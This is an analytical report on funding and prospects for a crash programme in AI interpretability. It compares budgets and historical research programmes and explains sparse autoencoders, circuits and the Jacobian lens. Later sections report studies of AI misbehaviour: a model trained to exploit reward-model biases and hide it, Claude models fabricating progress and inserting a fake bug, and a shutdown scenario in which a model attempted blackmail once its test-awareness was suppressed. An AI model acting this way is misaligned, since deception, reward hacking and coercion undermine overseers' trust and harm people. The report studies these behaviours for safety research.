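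The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could change the scale of private funding. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to two causes, health and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money. One per cent of the commitment would be $250 million, about seven times the Alignment Project's fund. But resilience can include work unrelated to understanding models, such as defences against cyberattacks, so the commitment is only weak evidence of future spending on interpretability.

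### Adding up the money

The table lists the main sums, converted at the exchange rate Reuters used, about $1.33 to the pound. It excludes the Genesis Mission and the British biosecurity and cyber programmes because their main purpose is not to make AI systems themselves understandable or safe. It also excludes the OpenAI Foundation because it is unclear how much of its $25 billion will support such research.

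| Programme | Amount | Kind of money | Role of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, present budget | About $80 million a year | Annual budget | Unknown share; testing is a major task |
| UK AI Security Institute, new money | £120 million ($160 million) | Promised in October 2026 | Unknown share |
| Alignment Project | £27 million ($36 million) | Grants to 60 projects | One of about ten fields |
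| Safeguarded AI | £59 million ($79 million) | Programme budget from 2024 | Not the main approach |
| CAISSI | About $10 million a year | Annual budget | Not the main task |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million | Federal support | The main purpose |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Science | More than $10 million | Grants to 27 projects | Unknown share |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | About $40 million | Planned grants | Unknown share |
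| FAR.AI | More than $30 million | Commitments from several funders | One of several subjects |

These amounts come to about $454 million, and a $160 million grant to the organisation Resolution brings the total to $614 million. This is a deliberately generous estimate of spending in 2026, because it counts several years' money as if it were all spent in one and includes £120 million that the institute has barely begun to receive. It also counts some money twice, because Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving helped to fund FAR.AI. The total omits smaller donors and most countries, but researchers probably still spend well below $614 million a year. A few missing grants of ordinary size would not change the comparison much.

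Interpretability's share is harder to estimate because only the National Deep Inference Fabric is mainly for interpretability. If a tenth of the remaining money also went to interpretability, the total would be about $70 million. The tenth is a guess based on the number of fields in the Alignment Project. Even if the true fraction were three times as high, interpretability would receive less than $200 million. The Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, about 40 times the full $614 million.

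### Comparing safety with capability

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is nearly $1,200 for every dollar in the safety total. The two figures are not directly comparable, because capital spending pays for assets that companies will use for years.

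Much of the money buys data centres that run finished models for customers, store their files or support older businesses such as search and advertising. Some of the computers serve safety researchers, for example through Amazon's credits for the Alignment Project. The figure also omits the salaries of the people who develop new models. A fair comparison would use what companies spend on research and training in one year.

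The headline figure can greatly exaggerate the gap. Suppose a company buys chips for $10 billion, uses them for five years and devotes a quarter of their time to research. The research then uses up $500 million worth of chips a year, one twentieth of the purchase price. If the same proportions applied to the full $725 billion, one year of research would account for about $36 billion. The five years and the quarter are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out salaries and chips bought in earlier years.

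*Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, directly estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with around $5 billion going to research and training and the rest to running models for users. The $5 billion is a better denominator than capital spending, but it covers one company two years ago and includes whatever compute OpenAI's own safety researchers used. The $36 billion from the previous calculation is about seven times as much, which seems plausible for the whole industry in 2026 because several other companies train frontier models and spending has grown.

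Operating expenses are a third possible measure. The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package* puts Anthropic's at more than $12 billion in 2025, but gives no source for the figure. Operating expenses would include salaries, which the other two measures omit, but also spending on sales and on serving customers.

| Spending on the other side | Amount | Safety total of $614 million as a share |
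|---|---|---|
| Planned capital spending of four companies, 2026 | About $725 billion | 0.08 per cent |
| Illustrative cost of research computing, based on that spending | About $36 billion | 1.7 per cent |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, 2025 | More than $12 billion | About 5 per cent |
| OpenAI's compute for research and training, 2024 | About $5 billion | 12 per cent |

The last two rows look better for safety only because they compare several countries' programmes with a single company. For the industry as a whole, a share of 1 to 2 per cent is a more reasonable estimate than 0.08 per cent, though it rests on invented proportions. Bengio and his colleagues asked for one third of AI research budgets, which would be $12 billion out of $36 billion, or about 20 times the safety total.

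### Safety spending inside companies

All these ratios omit frontier developers' spending on in-house interpretability and alignment research, which may be very large. The developers do not publish accounts that would let outsiders work out the amount. OpenAI writes that it invests "heavily" in this research but gives no figure, and its internal spending cannot be inferred from its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project (the dollar value of the £5.6 million).

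If the companies devoted 5 per cent of $36 billion to safety, they would spend $1.8 billion, about three times the safety total, and the combined share would be nearly 7 per cent. At 1 per cent, they would spend only $360 million, and outside funders would still provide most of the safety money. Nobody outside the companies can tell which case is closer to the truth, so the evidence does not support a claim that the world spends 1 per cent of its AI research money on safety.

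Better accounts would not show how safety spending compares with capability spending unless companies also agreed on what to count as safety. Training on human ratings, for example, makes a model both safer and easier to sell. If this training costs $200 million, one company might call all of it safety spending and another might call it product development. Research on a model's internal computation is easier to separate from product development, but a tool that exposes a hidden fault can also help engineers improve the product.

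A government could get much better figures by asking companies to report their spending in a few narrow categories, such as salaries and compute for teams that study models' internal computation. This would cost far less than a crash programme. It would also show whether public money was adding to company research or replacing it, which nobody can determine from grant announcements.

### How many people do the work

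Counting researchers avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't require dividing a data centre's costs between research and customers, but the counts are also uncertain. On Aschenbrenner's figures for 2023, there were at most 0.3 per cent as many technical safety researchers as machine learning researchers. Byrd's rough estimates a year later imply between 0.5 and 1 per cent.

The most detailed recent count, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on related subjects such as policy. The technical figure is double his estimate of 300 for 2022. He worked from lists of organisations and estimates of their staff, and could easily have missed people in universities or in companies that don't describe their work as safety research.

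The figure of 600 researchers covers all of technical safety, and nobody has a reliable count of those who work on interpretability alone. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, but many of them test models or study misuse. Aschenbrenner's total for machine learning research is no more precise, and it includes people who work on medical images or weather forecasts rather than frontier models. A comparison restricted to frontier developers would be more informative. On his figures for OpenAI in 2023, less than 2 per cent of the staff were on the team for aligning systems more capable than people, though others at the company also worked on safety.

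The ratio of researchers understates the difference in what the two sides can do, because their resources also differ greatly. A researcher at a frontier developer may be able to run experiments that cost millions of dollars, while an outside team can receive at most $50,000 in credits from Thinking Machines Lab.

On Byrd's figures, a one-third share would mean at least 25,000 people. To grow from 600 people to 25,000, the field would have to double more than five times, which would take about 16 years if it continued to double every three years.

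## When has a large research programme sped up a science?

A crash programme could hire researchers much faster than the field has grown on its own, but it might not get results any faster. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb less than three years after the Army took charge. Between 1974 and 2008 the US government spent more than five times as much on energy research as it had on the Manhattan Project, after adjusting for inflation. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, writes that people generally consider the energy programmes of the 1970s less successful than the bomb or the moon landings.

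### Surface area and runway

Levin and Maas explain such differences with two ideas. The "surface area" of a problem is how far it can be split into defined parts that many people can work on at once. A field is on the "runway" when its basic ideas are in place and large funding could bring the goal within reach in a few years.

Suppose a problem has ten steps, each of which takes one team a year. If every step depends on the one before, the work takes ten years however many teams there are. If the steps are independent, ten teams can finish in a year. Most research lies in between. If four of the steps form a chain and the other six are independent, three teams can finish in four years, and adding more teams won't shorten that time.

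Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had spent 0.4, 4 or even 40 per cent of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. James Chadwick had only just discovered the neutron, and nobody knew that a uranium atom could split, so the government could not have told physicists what to work on, even if it had hired every one in the country. By 1942, chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and physicists had estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, so planners could give separate teams separate tasks, such as enriching uranium, producing plutonium and working out the metallurgy.

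The Manhattan Project shows that a field can be ready for a large programme while its leaders are still wrong about important details. The planners expected to set off a bomb by firing one piece of material into another. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that this would not work with plutonium from a reactor, because the chain reaction would start too early and blow the bomb apart before much of the material had reacted. The laboratory had to reorganise around a different design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The planners also underestimated the budget. Stine cites an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and a final cost of $2.2 billion, an even larger overrun than the fivefold one that Wellerstein describes.

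Money mattered too. German scientists had the same basic knowledge, since fission was discovered in Germany, but without a serious production effort they never came close to building a bomb.

Levin and Maas wrote about building AGI, so applying their ideas to understanding AI is an extension. They describe three scenarios for AGI, and each has a counterpart for interpretability:

- The field is still approaching the runway. Levin and Maas thought this the most likely position for AGI in 2020. If interpretability is in this position, a government should first pay small teams to look for the missing ideas, because a crash programme would have little to organise.
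- The field is already on the runway, although few people have noticed. AGI would be in this position if companies could reach it just by enlarging existing systems. For interpretability, it would mean that current methods need only more people and computers.
- There is no runway, because everything depends on one last insight that costs almost nothing to apply. Funding more researchers might still make the insight likelier, but no director could schedule it.

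Levin and Maas consider the last scenario improbable for AGI. They point out that the most comparable projects, including the Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon landings and the Large Hadron Collider, were completed through large-scale engineering. But they list only successes. Problems that money could not solve rarely became famous projects, so the list is weak evidence of how often a runway exists.

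They also infer a field's position from the behaviour of well-informed people. In 2020 no AI laboratory had raised several billion dollars a year, which suggested to them that nobody had a convincing plan for AGI. By this test, the companies now spending hundreds of billions think they know how to use money to make models more capable, but their spending doesn't show that anyone knows how to use it to understand them. A company can see that a new model is stronger because it does more, while an explanation of the model may look convincing and be wrong. The models also change with every release, whereas uranium's properties stayed the same throughout the war.

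### What earlier projects cost

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in their most expensive year, according to Levin and Maas. They took the figure from Stine's report for the Congressional Research Service, which draws on an official history of the atomic programme and on federal budget tables. A rough calculation supports the figure for the Manhattan Project. The project cost $2.2 billion over five years, an average of $440 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of a GDP of about $220 billion in the mid-1940s. Spending in the peak year would have to be only twice that average to reach 0.4 per cent.

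The table compares these projects with others. The figures for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research come from Stine and are in 2008 dollars, and the rest come from Levin and Maas.

| Project | Length | Average cost a year | Peak share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 5 years | $4 billion | 0.4 per cent |
| Apollo programme | 14 years | $7 billion | 0.4 per cent |
| US energy research, 1974–2008 | 35 years | $3 billion | 0.1 per cent |
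| Human Genome Project | 13 years | $400 million | Not given |
| Large Hadron Collider, construction | About 10 years | $475 million | Not given |
| ITER fusion reactor, construction | 12 years | Just under $2 billion (projected) | Not given |
| International Space Station | 10 years | $11–15 billion | Not given |

The space station cost more per year than the Manhattan Project, even after adjusting for inflation, but it took a smaller share of a much larger economy. "On the scale of the Manhattan Project" can therefore mean very different sums. Matching the project's inflation-adjusted spending would cost a few billion dollars a year, while matching its share of the American economy in its peak year would cost about $124 billion in a single year today.

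Levin and Maas thought private companies could not afford the larger kind of effort, but the four largest spenders together plan to invest nearly six times that sum in 2026.

The Human Genome Project may be a more realistic comparison for interpretability. It cost $400 million a year, nearly six times the $70 million that, at a rough guess, governments, foundations and other outside funders now spend on the field.

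### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA, and its leaders announced in 2003 that they had finished. Many researchers could work on the problem at once. They already had a reliable method for reading short stretches of DNA, which Frederick Sanger had published in 1977, and they could cut the genome into pieces and send them to laboratories in several countries. They could also check the work by reading a piece again and counting the errors. The project's standard allowed no more than one error in 10,000 letters.

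Under these conditions, more funding could speed up the work. A laboratory that finishes 10 million letters a year would need 300 years to read the whole genome, but 30 such laboratories would need only 10. Better machines also shortened the work.

The project's leaders also chose a target that their methods could reach. The sequence they announced in 2003 left out about 8 per cent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that nobody could yet piece together. Other scientists filled these gaps only in 2022, so the project would have missed a target of the complete sequence by almost two decades.

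It is harder to say how much time public money saved in sequencing the genome. Sequencing machines were improving anyway, and in 1998 a private company, Celera, started a rival effort that pushed the public laboratories to work faster.

Wellerstein suggests the Human Genome Project as a possible model for work that brings together government laboratories, universities and companies. He adds that the project created new tools and methods, but that reaching its goal arguably produced little of tangible use by itself. A genome sequence shows the order of the letters but not what most of them do. Similarly, an interpretability programme might catalogue every pattern of activity in a large model and still leave people unable to tell whether the model would deceive them.

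### Strategic Computing

DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $100 million a year on it for a decade. Levin and Maas describe its aim as what people would now call AGI. DARPA promised narrower applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

These goals were fairly easy to check, because DARPA set dates by which the vehicle should drive at given speeds. But the engineers had no reliable method for computer vision. The vehicle had to find the edges of a road in camera images, and a program that did this in the morning could fail in the afternoon, when the shadows had moved. Engineers could add a rule for each new difficulty, but nobody knew how to write rules for all of them.

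DARPA's plan made matters worse by requiring chips, computers and software to advance together. A faster computer could not make the vehicle work while the vision software was unreliable. The money did help develop parallel computers, which were useful elsewhere. Self-driving vehicles and much of machine vision made their largest advances decades later, mostly with neural networks trained on huge collections of data.

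Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA wrongly believed it was on the runway. It made this mistake despite having clear milestones. The geneticists had already read short pieces of DNA when they asked for money to read three billion letters, whereas DARPA was paying engineers to scale up something that did not yet work.

### Disputed and conflicting goals

The Human Brain Project started in 2013 as a ten-year European programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. Many of his colleagues thought far too little was known about the brain to attempt this. Others doubted that a simulation would explain anything, since a perfect copy of a brain might be as hard to understand as the original.

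The dispute became public in 2014, when the project's leaders removed much of the research on thought and behaviour from its core. Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter that threatened a boycott. Critics also objected that some of the people deciding how to spend the money were receiving it. After outside mediation, the project changed its leadership in 2015 and focused more on shared data and computing tools for brain research. By its end in 2023 it had cost about €600 million and produced some useful tools, but it had not simulated a human brain.

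The Manhattan Project's leaders caused no comparable revolt when they dropped the centrifuge, because everyone agreed on the purpose and could see that the machines were failing. Neuroscientists had no such measure for comparing a simulation with an experiment on memory, so many saw the Human Brain Project's cuts as favouring one group's theory over another's. Central direction is much easier to accept when the people who lose funding can see why. In a survey of European AI policy, Stix (2021) names the Human Brain Project beside CERN as a possible model for large AI collaborations. The Human Brain Project's tools for sharing data may be worth copying, but its early governance is an example to avoid.

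Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted. According to Stine, the US government wanted a wider choice of energy sources, less damage to the environment and technologies that could make money. A synthetic fuel made from coal might serve the first goal but fail the other two. The government's Synthetic Fuels Corporation, founded to support projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell. It had also faced environmental objections, administrative problems and a lack of support from the Reagan administration.

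Another difference, according to Stine, is that the government itself was going to use the atomic bomb and the moon rocket, but it needed companies and households to buy the new energy technologies. A 2010 paper by British and American researchers, quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*, likewise argued that neither Manhattan nor Apollo depended on widespread adoption. A method for inspecting AI systems would fall between these cases, because a government could apply it to the systems it buys, but most of the benefit would depend on AI companies using it too. None of this proves that mixed goals or a lack of customers caused the disappointments in energy research, where spending was also a much smaller share of the economy than it was for Apollo.

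### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The nearest precedent for a large programme on understanding AI is DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its goal as AI systems whose models and decisions people can understand and "appropriately" trust. The intended users were mainly people without technical training in AI, such as an intelligence analyst who might want to know why a system had flagged certain activities for further investigation. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* calls such understanding essential for soldiers who will work alongside autonomous systems.

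DARPA chose eleven teams to develop explainable models and ways of presenting their explanations. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* (Daigle, 2017) reported that one team, led by the company Charles River Analytics, had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. If all twelve teams received that much, their contracts came to about $96 million, or $24 million a year. This estimate is rough because the teams had different tasks and may have received very different amounts. Spending $24 million a year would be about 6 per cent of the $409 million that DARPA requested for all its AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, according to Inside Defense, and about 6 per cent of the Human Genome Project's annual spending.

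Under the original plan, each team would test its technique on problems of its own choice for 18 months. The teams would then spend 30 months on one of two common problems, in data analysis or autonomous systems, so that the evaluators could compare them. DARPA dropped the common problems because it expected to learn more from a wide variety of tasks. The evaluators instead developed a system for scoring how well each team designed its experiment, including the choice of users, the hypothesis and the analysis. A high score therefore did not mean that a team's explanations were better than another team's.

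About 12,700 people took part in the experiments, and researchers guided roughly 1,900 of them. The managers concluded that no single explanation technique suits everyone, just as a doctor needs different words to explain a diagnosis to a patient and to a medical review board. Some teams found that more explainable models were also more accurate, perhaps because training a system to produce explanations gives it extra information about the task. The programme had assumed the opposite at the start. The psychology team was supposed to build a computer model of how explanation works, but this proved too ambitious, so it produced a descriptive account instead.

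The managers also acknowledged that measuring the value of an explanation was still difficult, and later evidence supports them. Researchers worked with the company Feedzai to test three popular explanation methods on professional fraud analysts. The methods show which features of an online purchase led a model to flag it. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports that the analysts made no better decisions with any of the methods than with the model's prediction alone. In a talk summarised in *Explainability in Focus* (2025), Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow complained that researchers still measure explanations in different ways and use different terms for what they measure.

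The programme's record is mixed. Its managers believe it stimulated research well beyond its own teams, which is plausible, although they were judging their own work. Some of the techniques it supported are close to today's interpretability research. One of them, network dissection, matches units inside an image-recognition model to things people can name, such as trees or doors. David Bau of the National Deep Inference Fabric helped develop it. But the programme had no common test for deciding which explanations to develop further and which to abandon. A larger budget would have paid for more techniques and experiments, but it might not have solved that problem.

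The programme's aim also limits the comparison. Its researchers mostly asked whether an explanation helped somebody use a system, while the calls for a crash programme are about faults that might be hidden in the system. An analyst may find an explanation useful even if it leaves out the one rule that would cause a disaster. The most capable systems have also changed since the programme began. Google researchers published the design behind today's large language models in June 2017, a month after the teams started work, and ChatGPT appeared the year after the teams finished.

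### How quickly returns diminish

Even in a well-organised field, twice the money rarely brings twice the progress. Levin and Maas note that hiring twice as many researchers with doctorates does not produce twice as many theoretical advances. Some of the new people will repeat each other's work, and others will be waiting for a result that nobody has yet. A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

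g = m^λ

Here m is how many times spending increases, and g is how many times faster the research goes. The exponent λ measures how strongly speed responds to spending. If λ is 1, doubling the spending doubles the speed, and if λ is 0, extra spending has no effect on speed. Rearranging the formula gives the increase in spending needed for a chosen speed-up, m = g^(1/λ). Doubling the speed takes 2² = 4 times the spending at λ = 0.5, and 2⁴ = 16 times at λ = 0.25.

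The table repeats the calculation for larger speed-ups, including the three- to sevenfold speed-up that, on Amodei's forecasts, interpretability would need from October 2026 to meet a 2027 deadline. The values of λ are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Speed-up | Spending needed if λ = 1 | Spending needed if λ = 0.5 | Spending needed if λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
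| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 81 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 7 times | 7 times | 49 times | 2,401 times |

Suppose interpretability now receives $70 million a year. Doubling its speed would take $280 million a year at λ = 0.5 and about $1.1 billion at λ = 0.25, and a government could afford either. Going seven times as fast would take $3.4 billion a year at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.25 it would take $168 billion, a larger share of the American economy than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. All these sums would be higher if the starting figure included companies' spending on their own research.

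Surface area largely determines λ. For reading DNA, λ was probably close to 1 once the machines worked, because each new machine could read a different piece. It would be close to 0 for a problem that depended on a single missing idea. λ can also rise over time if basic research divides a hard problem into parts that separate teams can solve, so that each later dollar speeds up the work more. Spending modestly on basic research for two years and then heavily on the parts could be cheaper than spending heavily from the start, though it would use two years of a short deadline.

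The formula also leaves out delays. Training people and building computer centres take time, so a budget that quadruples in January does not double the speed of research in February. Steps that must be done in order also set a minimum time, as in the example of the hundred teams.

### Conditions for success

These cases are too few and too different to show how much each condition matters by itself. They do suggest that a large programme has a good chance of speeding up a science when most of the following hold:

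1. The basic method already works on a small scale, as reading DNA did in 1990 and machine vision did not in 1983.
2. The goal is one that outsiders can check, and reaching it would provide the understanding that people want.
3. The work divides into parts that many teams can do at once, and much of it needs equipment that money can buy.
4. There are several ways around each likely obstacle, like the rival methods for producing bomb material.
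5. Tests show quickly which approaches work, and researchers agree on how to compare the results.
6. The scientists in the field accept the goal, and those who distribute the money do not also compete for it.
7. Somebody is ready to use the result, either the government itself or companies that have a reason to adopt it.
8. Leading researchers can say what they would do with a much larger budget. Levin and Maas treat an admission that they could not use it well as evidence that the runway is still some way off.

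## Does interpretability have a plan that more money could carry out?

Interpretability researchers can already explain some of what a model does, so a large programme would have methods to build on. But they disagree about whether their best-known method divides a model into the right parts, and about whether anyone should still try to understand a model completely.

In January 2025, 29 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of what the field still couldn't do. It calls the work reverse engineering, in which researchers divide a model into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the description is right. All three steps have serious problems.

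### Breaking a model into features

Neurons look like the natural parts of a network. In early work on image models, researchers found neurons that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars. According to Amodei, a car neuron took input from the wheel neurons and became more active if there were wheels below what it was responding to.

Most neurons in language models respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons. The patterns overlap but rarely interfere with each other, because any one text involves only a few concepts.

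Suppose a layer of a model has two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It could represent "dog" as (1, 0), meaning an activity of 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, "rain" as (0, 1) and "Paris" as (1, 1). Neither neuron has a single meaning, since the first is active for both dogs and Paris, and the second for both rain and Paris. This works as long as texts rarely mention dogs and rain together, because those two patterns add up to (1, 1), the pattern for Paris.

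A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the activity at one layer. Each recording is a list of numbers, x.
2. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list, f. Each entry in f stands for one possible concept, and nearly all entries should be zero.
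3. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the few entries that are not zero. Every entry has its own pattern of activity, d, and the decoder adds these patterns together: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Training adjusts both halves to make the following sum as small as possible, in a common version of the method:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder has rebuilt the activity. The second penalises using many concepts at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example, the autoencoder could rebuild (1, 1) from "dog" and "rain", with a penalty of 2λ, or from "Paris" alone, with a penalty of λ. It will use "Paris", which is usually correct but is wrong for a story about a dog in the rain.

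Anthropic's researchers used this method to find 30 million patterns, or features, in Claude 3 Sonnet. Some are surprisingly subtle, such as one for hedging or hesitating and one for kinds of music that express discontent. Amodei guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. If Sonnet contains that many, the researchers have found about 3 per cent of them.

That percentage is a poor measure of progress because researchers choose how many features an autoencoder can have. A small autoencoder may find one feature for cats, while a larger one finds separate features for Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine Coons, and neither gives the true number of cat features.

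A more informative test is to replace the model's activity with the autoencoder's version and see how much worse the model performs. When researchers did this to GPT-4, using 16 million features, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, performed 10 per cent worse on a task with autoencoders trained on text for that task, and 40 per cent worse with autoencoders trained on the full range of text. The features therefore leave out much of what these models use, though the GPT-4 result doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the model is unexplained, since a model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do a great deal.

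A larger autoencoder makes smaller errors but costs more to train. At the extreme, an autoencoder with a separate feature for every piece of text would reconstruct the model's activity perfectly but explain nothing.

These gaps matter most to people looking for hidden faults. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a feature for words beginning with "e" that stays inactive for "elephant", because a separate elephant feature has absorbed that information. An auditor who relied on a "deception" feature could miss one kind of deception for the same reason. The training text also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations did. Researchers therefore can't be sure that their training text includes what is needed to bring out a form of deceit they haven't thought of.

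### From features to circuits

Features don't come with labels, so researchers usually look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common, or use another AI model to produce the guess. These guesses can be badly wrong. In one experiment on BERT, an older language model, people gave the same pattern of activity very different meanings depending on which collection of texts they saw.

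A better check is to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. Researchers use the same idea to trace circuits, which are groups of features that affect one another. In the Dallas example, a circuit for "located within" links the Dallas feature to the Texas feature, which helps activate the Austin feature.

To find these links, researchers calculate how much a small change in one feature would change each later feature. They can then test a link by replacing a feature. If the Texas feature matters, swapping it for the California feature should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it some other way.

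Researchers at Anthropic have also traced how a model plans its rhymes before writing a line of poetry, and how it uses the same concepts in several languages. *J-Space* (2026), a sceptical article on the Hugging Face website, lists these among many earlier claims to have read a model's mind.

Each of these accounts covers a narrow kind of task. When Amodei wrote his essay, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. Suppose a model contained one million and a researcher could understand one a day. At 220 working days a year, one researcher would need about 4,500 years. A thousand researchers could finish in four and a half years, but by then its developer would have replaced the model several times. Hiring more people to study circuits by hand is therefore not a realistic plan for understanding a frontier model completely.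 Researchers would have to automate most of the work or decide which circuits matter.

### Searching for faults

Explaining the answer to a geography question doesn't show that these methods can find a dangerous fault. Anthropic's auditing experiment, in which several teams found a planted fault, was a more relevant test. Anthropic had trained a model to believe that the scoring systems used in AI training had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. It had also trained the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Some teams could study the model's internals, while others could only question it. But an experiment on one model with one planted fault can't show how often interpretability tools would succeed.

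In July 2026, Anthropic published a much cheaper method that picked up traces of the same fault. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It turns the activity in the middle of a model's computation into a ranked list of words. To build the lens, they calculated how a tiny change in the activity at one layer would affect the model's final layer, from which it produces its next word, both at once and later in the text. They then averaged the results over a thousand texts:

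J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at the chosen layer)

J is a large table of numbers. Multiplying it by the model's activity on a new text gives a list of the words that this activity generally makes the model more likely to produce. Without the averaging, the list would depend too much on how the model used a concept in one particular text.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model from the auditing experiment, using ordinary requests such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, and never appeared there for a version of the model without the planted fault. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have seen them in a list alongside "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would have had to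 guess that they mattered.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He was also impressed but raised another doubt. He suspects that training a narrow fault into a model can make the subject of that training unusually prominent in everything the model does, so faults that arise naturally might be much harder to see.

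The lens has also helped to explain strange behaviour in commercial models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes a test in which an auditor supplied false search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and instead reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. While the model was processing the results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had classified the results as an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda admits that he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on a first reading.

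In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. The lens listed "panic" at the point where the model changed course, and "fake" before its text contained any word related to deception. In both cases, the auditors could already see from the model's output that something had gone wrong. The lens gave them a likely reason, but explaining a known fault is easier than finding one that has not yet affected the output.

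One experiment suggests that safety tests can make a model look safer than it is. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an assistant that learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, but in 71 per cent of them its written reasoning identified the situation as a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from its activity, the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Nanda thinks part of the effect may have arisen simply because the change stopped the model from writing such words, which altered the reasoning that followed.

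### Comparison with simpler methods

These tools would be a poor use of a large budget if cheaper ones did the same job. An auditor can ask the model questions, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Researchers can also use a few hundred labelled examples to train a probe, a simple detector for one concept in the model's activity. Sharkey and colleagues found that fair comparisons with such alternatives on realistic tasks were still uncommon, and that the interpretability methods tested so far had not been consistently useful.

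In one of the successes, researchers found a single feature that was more accurate than the official labels on a standard set of sentences for testing language models. But *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes an Anthropic study of how a Claude Sonnet model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test, in which simple steering was more effective than more complex methods. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activity or subtracting it, and researchers can often find a suitable pattern without an autoencoder.

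The Jacobian lens is a fairly simple method. Gurnee and colleagues gave several tools in turn to an AI agent that audits other models. By Nanda's account, the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders in some settings but much worse at detecting when a model switched languages or exploited a flaw in how its work was scored. Nanda expects autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the lens does, along with many more unimportant ones.

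His own group tried to repeat the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They confirmed the central claims, but the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or because the group had made mistakes. They also tried the lens on a model with 397 billion weights, which took about an hour on eight powerful chips. Since the method needs so little computing, many university groups could test it on large open models, so lack of money is no longer the main obstacle to this kind of research.

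### How close is the 2027 goal?

Anthropic's goal for 2027 is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems. By October 2026, no published result had come close to showing that it could. Researchers would need to test their methods on a representative collection of problems and measure what share they detect and how many false alarms they produce. So far, they have a handful of planted faults and some well-chosen examples from audits.

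Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to suggest explanations that an auditor might not have considered. He does not expect it to reliably flag everything important, and he adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar". His standard is stricter than Anthropic's, which requires detecting only "most" problems. But he also expects many false positives, which could make even a method that detects most problems impractical.

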